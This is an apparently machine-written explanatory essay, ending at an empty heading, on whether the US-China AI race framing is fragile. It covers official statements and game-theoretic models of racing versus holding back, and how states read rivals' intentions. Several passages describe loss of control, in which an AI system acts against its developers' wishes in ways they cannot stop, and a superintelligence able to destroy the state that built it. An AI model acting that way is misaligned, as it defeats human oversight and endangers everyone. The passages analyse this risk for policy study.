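# AI policy and predictions of what rivals intend: is the strategic rivalry framing fragile?

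## What is the rivalry framing of AI, and which predictions does it rest on?

The rivalry framing of artificial intelligence (AI) describes AI development as a contest with a rival state or firm that one must not lose. In American politics the rival is usually China. Politicians and executives tend to use this framing when somebody proposes to regulate AI or slow it down, and their case then depends on guesses about what the rival wants and how it would respond to restraint. If those guesses are even slightly wrong, the policy may be wrong too.

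A December 2025 executive order on state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025) is a clear example of the rivalry framing. In it, President Donald Trump wrote that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that, to win, American AI companies must be free of cumbersome regulation. On this basis, he gave the Attorney General thirty days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and told the Secretary of Commerce to list the "onerous" ones within ninety days. He also had the Commerce Department cut off states with such laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Trump gave other reasons too, such as the burden on start-ups of complying with fifty sets of rules. But the order treats the race as a known fact, without naming the adversaries or estimating how close they are or how much a state law would delay an American company.

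US politicians applied the same reasoning to a larger proposal in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, asked the industry to slow down. Trump refused two days later, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a post quoted in Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*, he blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that he said pleased only China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that if Congress rushed safety rules into law, the country would lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz had said the week before that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Both remarks are in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

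These politicians were turning down a request to hold back, which means slowing development enough to meet a safety standard, without stopping it. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting less safety work as a result.

### The official wording since 2024

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the first of its 32 recommendations. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, but the Commission meant something stronger. Its report describes systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Decoder's *US Congress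 pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* also quotes the commissioners as calling the United States and China "neck and neck". They were describing critical and emerging technologies in general, where the leader varies by technology, so the phrase doesn't show which country they thought was closer to AGI.

The executive branch then adopted the language of winning. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover, and in its preamble Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, on the grounds that competitors were racing to exploit the same technologies. In an executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), he attributed the American lead to talent and to a refusal to stifle innovation with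 regulation. The order does contain a voluntary safety measure, under which developers may give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to thirty days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump added a clause stating that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing.

On 19 November 2026, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as the Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports. He called the technology "super intelligence", which is the official new name for AI. On 29 September 2026, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence. Researchers use "superintelligence"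 differently, to mean AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and no such system is known to exist.

Washington has acted less single-mindedly than its wording suggests. In the same month, the administration agreed with China on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. It has also loosened export controls on advanced chips more than once. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this loosening as a sign that the American government has not raced consistently either.

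### Five premises

Officials who use the framing seldom spell the argument out. To get from "there is a rival" to "we should not hold back", it needs something like this:

1. The rival is trying to reach the same goal, usually AGI or superintelligence. (Intention)
2. The rival could get there first if we held back. (Capability)
3. Whoever is first gains a lasting advantage. (Technology)
4. The rival would use that advantage badly. (Intention)
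5. The rival would not hold back if we did. (Intention)

A rival's intentions are what it wants and plans to do, and its capabilities are what it can do with its chips, models, money and people. Analysts usually find capabilities easier to observe, since a data centre is hard to hide, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles. Two of the premises about intentions are also conditional. They concern what a government would do with a power that nobody has yet had, and how it would respond to restraint that nobody has yet shown. Even a perfectly placed spy who learned this year's plan might not learn either, because the leaders themselves may not know.

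The rivalry framing depends on all five premises. If China is not pursuing AGI, or could not reach it first even if America slowed down, then America risks little by holding back. If coming second is survivable, or if the winner would behave decently, then losing would be a disappointment but not a catastrophe. If Beijing would hold back in return, both countries can do the safety work without either falling behind.

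The premise that politicians express most vividly is that the rival would misuse its advantage. Vice President JD Vance has worried that Americans who paused for safety could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. is the People's Republic of China). *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that two members of Congress, Brian Mast and Jim Banks, fear that China is eroding the American lead, and its headline casts the United States as the superhero. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a more careful version in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which is among the best-known arguments for racing. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues grant that this fear is reasonable, and add that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

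China's government has also rejected calls to slow down, which is the most direct evidence about whether China would hold back. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing views the idea as an American effort to assert technological dominance. This is fairly good evidence that China would reject a slowdown designed by the United States, but weaker evidence about what it would do if American companies visibly slowed down first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all.

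The argument draws much of its force from a claim about the technology, that whoever is first gains a lasting advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the full version the dominance doctrine and reconstructs it from its proponents' writings. In this account, AI systems eventually do most of the research that produces better AI systems. Progress then compounds, so even a small lead widens. The leader uses its systems for weapons research and develops, for instance, cyberattacks that could disable a rival's ability to retaliate. This gives it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and it can shut down everyone else's AI programmes by threat or by force. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that a lead of only months would be enough.

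The doctrine assumes that the winner keeps its own AI under control. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with the view that developers will lose control, meaning that an AI system will act against their wishes in ways they cannot stop. The two camps largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether the winner or the AI itself will end up with the advantage.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the lead would not last, because AI knowledge leaks and a leader's success shows followers which approaches work. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The company disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson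 concede that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. In these cases the advantage lies in factories and in know-how that can't be learned from published papers. They also concede that self-improving AI could produce a durable lead, but respond that diminishing returns are the norm in technology.

Their evidence is strongest for products on public sale, but the dominance doctrine concerns a system that its developer keeps inside the laboratory and uses to develop the next one. Followers would learn about such a system mainly by spying. Arbel and Tokson expect them to spy, and describe security at American AI companies as often inadequate against state-backed intruders. But followers would still need time to use what they stole, and they would not have enough if Aschenbrenner is right about the timescale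 of months. The scenario is also less remote than it was. Rendall and colleagues think early stages of AI-driven AI research are arguably visible already, given how much engineering coding agents now do.

### Dropping one premise

The atomic bomb shows how much depends on whether an advantage lasts. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen observes that the Second World War would surely have turned out differently had Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union built the bomb first. The race mattered in that war, but it is much less clear that coming second, third or fourth made such a difference in the Cold War. Roggeveen is responding to the writer Dan Wang, who thinks Chinese laboratories are close enough behind to follow quickly if an American one reaches superintelligence, so the United States could not keep a monopoly on it, just as it could not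 keep one on the bomb.

Suppose China's lead would last only a year, but the rest of the argument is true: China wants AGI, would reach it a year before an America that held back, would use its lead badly and would not slow down in return. Holding back would then leave America behind for a year but give it a year for safety work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous it is to be behind and how dangerous it is to go without the safety work. Being behind might be very dangerous if the two countries were on the edge of war, which is why Roggeveen says the answer depends partly on what kind of struggle they are in. Still, America would have to weigh the risks of slowing down against the benefits, and could no longer rule it out from the start.

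Someone who accepts all five premises still has to make a similar comparison. Together, the premises establish that losing would be terrible, but not that racing would be less terrible, because a race brings its own danger of loss of control. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, made the comparison openly when he said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend). He may be right about some systems, but that is a further judgement that no fact about China settles. People who accept the rivalry can also reach the opposite judgement. Aschenbrenner wanted a big lead partly so that the United States could use some of it to work on safety at the critical moment, and Amodei's call for a slower pace included keeping democracies as far ahead of autocracies as possible,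 to gain "breathing room".

### Fragile, and false

A policy is fragile if its recommendation reverses under a small, plausible change in a belief it rests on. This is a different fault from resting on a false belief. Suppose a planner is 80 per cent sure of each of the five premises and treats them as independent. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If racing is the better policy whenever this chance is above 30 per cent (a threshold invented for this example), the planner should race. But if the planner is only 75 per cent sure of each premise, a difference too small for most intelligence evidence to confirm or rule out, the joint chance drops to about 24 per cent and the planner should hold back.

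That policy is fragile. A colleague who is 95 per cent sure of each premise puts the chance that all of them are true at 77 per cent, or 59 per cent if she lowers her confidence in each to 90. She should race either way, so her policy is not fragile, though it may well be mistaken if her confidence has no basis. The first planner may be right. If the evidence supports 80 per cent confidence in each premise, racing is the correct bet by the planner's own standard, and the premises may all turn out to be true. Holding back can also be fragile, since someone who holds back at a joint chance of 24 per cent is as exposed to a small error as someone who races at 33.

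The premises are not independent. A government determined to build superintelligence is also less likely to hold back when others do, so the chance that all the premises hold is probably higher than the product of their separate probabilities. A single piece of news about that government's aims could also change several of these beliefs at once.

### Three positions, and the same questions between companies

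Aschenbrenner and the 2024 Commission hold that the race is real and must be won. Arbel and Tokson consider it largely a story, with no finish line and no lasting prize. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, holds that US-associated actors, including the technology industry, built and promoted almost all of that story. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore takes a third position, that the two countries have reason to compete whatever anyone intends. He describes them as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both held back. If Capri is right, much of the effort to work out Beijing's intentions is beside the point, since a peaceable rival would have the same reason to speed up as an aggressive one.

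The same argument applies to rivalry between companies. A rival company's goal is easier to predict than a rival state's, because company heads announce it. Amadori and colleagues cite Altman on turning OpenAI's aim towards superintelligence, and the head of the Chinese firm Alibaba on making AGI its primary objective. A lasting advantage is as doubtful between companies as it is between states. Anthropic once told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. It is early to judge that forecast, but in May 2026 Arbel and Tokson still saw the laboratories changing places on the leaderboards from month to month. Unlike rival states, companies in one country can all be restrained by a single law, so that none has to predict what the others will do. In September 2026 Johnson gave China as his reason for declining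 to hurry such a law.

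## When does the right policy depend on what a rival will do?

Whether a rival would hold back matters a great deal in some situations and not at all in others. Suppose a government and its rival each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. The government's payoff is 4 if both hold back, 0 if it holds back alone, T if it races alone, and P if both race. If the rival holds back with probability q, the government's average payoff is 4q from holding back and Tq + P(1 − q) from racing. Different values of T and P produce four different games.

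| T (racing alone) | P (both race) | Game | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Assurance game | Hold back only if q exceeds 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Race at every q |
| 5 | −3 | Chicken | Race only if q exceeds 3/4 |
| 3 | −3 | Harmony | Hold back at every q |

In the assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4q and racing is worth 2q + 1, so holding back is better only when q is above one half. A policy based on an estimate near one half is therefore fragile, since a government should race if it puts q at 0.45 but hold back if it puts q at 0.55.

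In the prisoner's dilemma, racing has an expected payoff of 4q + 1, which is one more than holding back, whatever the probability q that the rival holds back. Alex Capri sees the United States and China as playing this game. Both sides end up with 1 when they could have had 4, but the right policy for each doesn't depend on what its rival intends.

In Chicken, racing is worth 8q − 3, and a race between both sides is so disastrous that a government would rather give way than match a racing rival. It should race only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the rival will give way. Evidence that the rival is cautious therefore supports racing in Chicken but holding back in the assurance game, so an analyst who reads the rival correctly but mistakes the game could give exactly the wrong advice. In the last game, racing is worth 6q − 3, which is less than the 4q from holding back for every possible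 q, so the rival's plans are again irrelevant.

So the charge of fragility can apply in only two of the four games, and even there only to a government whose estimate is near the threshold. How much the government loses by choosing wrongly is a separate question. Suppose that in the assurance game it believes q is 0.4, and races, when q is really 0.8. It gets 2.6 on average instead of 3.2, a loss of 0.6. If it believes q is 0.6, and holds back, when q is really 0.2, it gets 0.8 instead of 1.4, and again loses 0.6. But if it believes q is 0.49 when q is really 0.51, it still picks the wrong policy but loses only 0.02. Fragility is therefore serious when the government's belief may be badly wrong, as it may well be if the rival government is secretive.

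### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Nobody can observe T and P for AI, so theorists derive them from assumptions about the technology. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) do this in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. In their model, exactly one of two countries develops AGI. That country gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount B. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one races, the other still has a chance x, which is below one half. Racing by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, war or loss of control.

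A country that races alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the gain is 16. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10 and an assurance game if c is 20. The paper's title therefore covers only one of the two cases, although Abraham and colleagues expect countries to keep accelerating until they share an understanding of the risks and have some means of coordinating.

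Their payoffs also imply how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back. It should hold back itself only if q exceeds the gain from racing alone divided by c. In the example, the required confidence is 80 per cent when c is 20, 50 per cent when c is 32, and 10 per cent when c is 160. It never drops to zero, because if the rival races, both countries incur c anyway and the one that holds back only reduces its own chance of winning.

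That last feature comes from the debatable assumption that both countries bear the full loss even when the careful one gets there first and the hurried AGI never arrives. If they instead bear it only when a country that raced wins, a second racer adds danger, because it removes the chance that the careful country wins. With the same numbers and any loss above about 53, each country then does best to hold back even against a rival that is certain to race. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. They consider a game of chicken unrealistic, and it is harder to produce, since the second racer would have to add more danger than the first.

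*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, likewise finds that cooperation may become possible once a model of the race includes accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment.

### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify racing to superintelligence support the case against racing. They grant that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, a state that races must get past three dangers in turn.

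The first risk is war, because if an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. It might use cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike and gamble that the war would stay small. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways America might avoid an attack. China might not realise what is at stake, but then it isn't racing and America has no reason to race either. America might keep the project secret, but construction on that scale is hard to hide. Or China might think it can win, in which case the race is too close for either side to spend time on safety. Preventing China from stealing the research would give it more reason to attack, while failing to prevent it would speed up China's own project.

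The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in absolute terms, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it both worse and more likely. It would be worse because a system that can defeat every army can also destroy the state that built it. The risk rises because a lead becomes decisive only if AI improves extremely fast; otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. That speed leaves little time to work out how to control each new system.

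The last danger is that the project might end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer not to build superintelligence as long as it trusted the other not to. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game. The first two dangers follow fairly naturally from the racers' own premises. The third applies less equally to the two states, because China's leaders have no liberal democracy to lose, although they may well fear whoever would control the superintelligence.

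Showing that racing is dangerous does not show that each side would hold back if the other did, and an example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much trust that may take. In it, America has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which America considers just as bad, so America builds. It would do better to hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman can reply that the example leaves out war and upheaval at home. If these raised the total danger of building to 50 per cent, America would do better to hold back whenever it was more than 50 per cent sure that China would.

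Katzke and Futerman's payoff table suggests that a state needs far less confidence that its rival will hold back. As printed, the table makes holding back the best choice whatever the other side does, which contradicts their text. Swapping the two payoffs for one-sided racing turns it into a trust dilemma in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be far from perfect and still work. They may be right, but their conclusion depends on mutual restraint having a much higher payoff than any other outcome, and a government that finds their 10 per cent example more realistic will want much more reassurance.

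*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how much danger would change the game. Its model assumes that the benefit of winning the race equals the harm of losing it, and defines "doom" as the outcome in which the winner loses control of its AI. Racing alone stops being attractive once the expected harm from doom exceeds the expected benefit of winning. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of doom. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

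The post responds to Hunter Ash, who had argued the opposite on social media. Ash said nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without firing them, whereas building superintelligence and using it are the same act. In his view, a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds a superintelligence that works. He concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. The post also quotes Aschenbrenner, who thought any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable in a tight race because each side would fear that the other was about to break out.

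Ash's figure is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good, but his underlying worry still applies when the game changes. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover point is a 10 per cent chance of doom, where a state should hold back only if it is certain that its rival will. At a 20 per cent chance, it needs to be 44 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. That assumes losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good. If losing is five times as bad, the state needs to be 71 per cent sure at the same chance of doom. Fear of losing can't turn this assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the amount of trust required.

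Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also argue, on different grounds, that AI competition resembles a stag hunt, the older name for the assurance game. In Rousseau's example, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Their main reason is that AI models aren't used up, so one person can run a DeepSeek model without depriving anybody else of it. The "race" they reject is the game of chicken, which they illustrate with the cliff-top car contest in *Rebel Without a Cause*.

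This is persuasive about trade, and about avoiding accidents and dangerous misunderstandings, where both countries can gain. But whether a game is a stag hunt depends on how each side ranks the outcomes. If a lead in AI brings military dominance, only one country can have it, even if the software circulates freely. Replacing a prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt also makes policy more dependent on predictions, because a player's best choice in a stag hunt depends on what the others will do, while in a prisoner's dilemma it doesn't.

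### When knowing more makes the race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that better intelligence about rivals can make an AI race more dangerous. The paper, which a journal published in 2016, is the starting point for much of the later work. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, which runs from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

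Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. If no team knows any capability, not even its own, all n teams choose a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap between the top two matters. A leader with a lead of Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1, so it takes almost no precautions when the top two are nearly level. If the leader chose a higher level, the runner-up would find it worth cutting its own safety to overtake.

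If two teams have maximum enmity and μ = 2, their skill can differ by up to twice what a team gains by abandoning safety altogether. The formulas then give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak has reason to take more risk to compensate, and a leader that learns its rival is close has reason to drop precautions.

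In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, than when they know more. But when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if they know each other's capabilities and 78 per cent if each knows only its own.

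The knowledge here is about capabilities. The teams already know one another's aims, since they all want to win and dislike losing equally, and the race still becomes dangerous. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are also particularly dangerous. In that model, investment in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

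In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams set their safety level once and can't react to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets them react, which changes the effect of information. In its model, two firms adjust their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the further ahead the firm gets, the more likely the disaster can become. When this danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, the firms can sustain a safe pace, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both a safe pace and permanent racing are possible, and what a firm should do depends on what it expects the other to do.

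Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle range. A leading firm slows down to let its rival catch up, hoping both will then keep to a safe pace, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start, a loss of about 1.5 per cent. This figure depends on the chosen parameters and counts only lost profits, not harm to society.

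Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model. If a firm can conceal its internal systems until it deploys them, it can build a bigger lead before its rival notices, so it gains more by cheating. At intermediate levels of danger, firms keep to the safe pace only if this delay is short enough. The two results are compatible. In a single choice, a team uses what it knows about its rivals to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In a continuing contest, a firm can also use that knowledge to respond when a rival speeds up, which discourages speeding up. Secrecy about capabilities therefore isn't reliably safer, despite the best-known result in the field. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety, and Abraham and colleagues cite their work among research on how changes in what rivals know can promote cooperation.

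Fudenberg and Koh's model also shows why it is hard to infer intentions from behaviour. Even when both firms follow the strategy that leads to a safe pace, the one behind races until it has caught up. A firm that meant to race for ever would also race while behind, so a leader that sees its follower racing can't tell whether the follower intends to stop once it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

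### Unequal rivals, repeated play and larger groups

The RAND model treats the two countries as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this assumption and let one state be ahead in the race to superintelligence. In their model, each state either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level, they race unless both fear catastrophe enough. If they fear it more, they may end up in an assurance game or, at the extreme, each pause whatever the other does. When one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call subversion. The leader pauses because it is confident of winning anyway and fears a catastrophe more than being overtaken. It should do so even though it fully expects its rival to race, which is the usual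 objection to restraint.

Their preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe. The 15 per cent comes from surveys of researchers' opinions, and a different figure would move every boundary. The possibility of subversion still usefully corrects models with equal players, because it makes the size of the lead as important as the rival's plans.

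Timing matters as much as inequality. In the opening example the rival can't respond to what the government does, but real rivals watch each other. Suppose the government's payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, and the rival holds back with 80 per cent probability if the government holds back, but only 20 per cent if it races. The expected payoff is then 3.2 for holding back and 1.8 for racing. Racing was the right choice at every q only because q didn't depend on what the government did, so the rival's intentions matter again once it can respond.

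In game theory, players who meet indefinitely can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI differs from this textbook case because its arrival ends the game. In their extended model, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the countries can sustain restraint as long as mutual restraint brings better interim returns than a race. If it is likely to arrive, those returns count for little compared with the prize of AGI. By the same logic, an agreement would be easier to keep while AGI still seems distant, although the model itself keeps the chance of arrival constant.

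Some experimental evidence suggests that people's choices depend on what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development at different levels of private risk. They chose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was as high as 90 per cent, but some still did so because the better choice depended on what the others did. In an accompanying evolutionary model, low risk favours players who are always unsafe, while high risk favours players who are conditionally safe. The pattern fits a shift from a prisoner's dilemma towards an assurance game as danger grows, though heads of government may not behave like participants in an experiment.

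Adding players usually makes disaster more likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with no information, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero with two teams and 60 per cent with five. The case where each team knows only its own capability is a partial exception, because with many teams the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. Adding players also makes trust harder. In an assurance game that requires everyone to hold back, a government that is 80 per cent sure that each of three rivals will do so is only 51 per cent sure that all three will, if the rivals decide independently.

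### Disagreement about the payoffs

All these models assume that each player is sure what the outcomes are worth. Real governments are not, and a small doubt about the payoffs can matter more than a large one about the rival. In the opening example, with P = 1, suppose the government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that T is 3 and a 40 per cent chance that it is 5. Its average estimate of T is 3.8, and it should hold back only if q exceeds 83 per cent. If it were sure that T was 3, q would only have to exceed 50 per cent. Now suppose it is sure that T is 3 but thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that P is −3 rather than 1. Its average estimate of P is then 0, and it should hold back if there is any chance that the rival will. Two officials can therefore agree on how likely China is to hold back and still recommend opposite policies, because they disagree about how dangerous the technology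 is.

Governments may also disagree about which game they are in. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the benefits and risks in the same way, and list this among the limits of their model. Suppose that Washington thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma while Beijing thinks it is in an assurance game. Washington races regardless of what it expects Beijing to do. Beijing would have held back if it had expected Washington to do the same, but it expects Washington to race, so it races too. American officials would then see Beijing racing, as they had predicted, even though Beijing would have preferred that neither country race.

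## How well have states predicted their rivals' intentions?

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether governments can distinguish a rival that races out of fear from one that would race anyway. Governments have made serious errors in both directions, racing against programmes that barely existed and trusting a rival that was breaking its word on a vast scale.

### Why intentions are hard to read

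Sebastian Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that great powers cannot confidently judge one another's intentions. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the state's plans for using force, and they can lie if asked. In a 2015 policy brief for International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, he adds that all kinds of states have reasons to mislead. An aggressor may pose as peaceful so that its victims relax, while a peaceful state may pose as aggressive to deter attack.

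Rosato also rejects the usual indirect clues to intentions. Shared ideology is weak evidence of peaceful intentions, since Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. A state's goals don't reveal its intentions either, because a state that wants only security may plan to get it by destroying its rivals. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 couldn't separate defensive weapons from offensive ones, so buying "defensive" weapons is a poor sign of peaceful plans. Joining an international institution is also a poor sign, because powerful states can ignore its rules.

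Even a perfect reading of a rival's intentions would soon go out of date, because a new leader may have new plans and a current one may reconsider. Rosato concludes that if China's rise continues, the United States and China will compete intensely, each arming because it is uncertain about the other. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe.

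Rosato's argument supports less than he concludes. A government can usually act without being confident about its rival's intentions, because it only needs to know whether the probability that the rival will cooperate is above or below some threshold, such as one half in the simplest assurance game. And if intentions are unreadable, a forecast of hostility is as poorly founded as a forecast of friendliness. Rosato can therefore derive competition from ignorance only by also assuming that misplaced trust does more harm than misplaced suspicion. That assumption is plausible when the danger is a surprise invasion, but much less obvious when competing is itself dangerous.

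### Costly signals

Other scholars think a state can reveal its intentions through costly signals, which are acts whose losses or risks a state with other intentions would not accept. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that such signals can work between trustworthy states, provided that they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Charles Glaser has long argued that arms policy can reveal a state's motives, and he, Kydd and colleagues replied directly to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015).

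Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model as a game with two rounds. Each state is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. A state of either type loses 1 if it cooperates and the other state takes advantage, and gets nothing if neither cooperates. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from taking advantage of the other state. For a hostile state, these two figures are reversed. A weight, α, multiplies the first round's payoffs to set how much that round matters relative to the second.

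Suppose each state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is benign. In a single round, a benign state would refuse to cooperate, because it would need at least a 50 per cent chance that the other is benign. With two rounds, it can use the first as a test. When α is between 0.4 and 0.67, benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones don't, so each learns whether the other is benign. If α is lower, a hostile state also has reason to cooperate in the first round, because it loses little by feigning friendship and can strike in the second. If α is higher, a benign state has too much to lose by cooperating in the first round.

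When the initial chance t is below one half, the useful range for α runs from 2t to 2t/(1 − 2t). This range never closes, so Kydd could answer Rosato that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range becomes very narrow as t falls. At a 10 per cent chance it runs from 0.20 to 0.25, and at 5 per cent only from 0.10 to 0.11. Two governments that deeply distrust each other would have to choose a first step of almost exactly the right importance, without knowing how much the other trusts them or values the issue.

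Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, benign players identified each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than the model implies, and even the best signals left them quite unsure of each other. Low initial trust also made reassurance noticeably harder. These results may not apply to heads of government, but there is little reason to expect politicians to be more trusting.

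Surveys suggest that misjudgments of a rival's intentions come partly from how people interpret its signals. *Price of Peace* (2020), a study of costly signals and the Iran nuclear deal, found that the people who needed reassurance least changed their minds most, so the signals drove opinions further apart. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022), a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, found that respondents took other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but doubted conciliatory ones. A rival would therefore have to do far more to convince American hawks of its good intentions than of its bad ones.

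### What leaders and intelligence services look at

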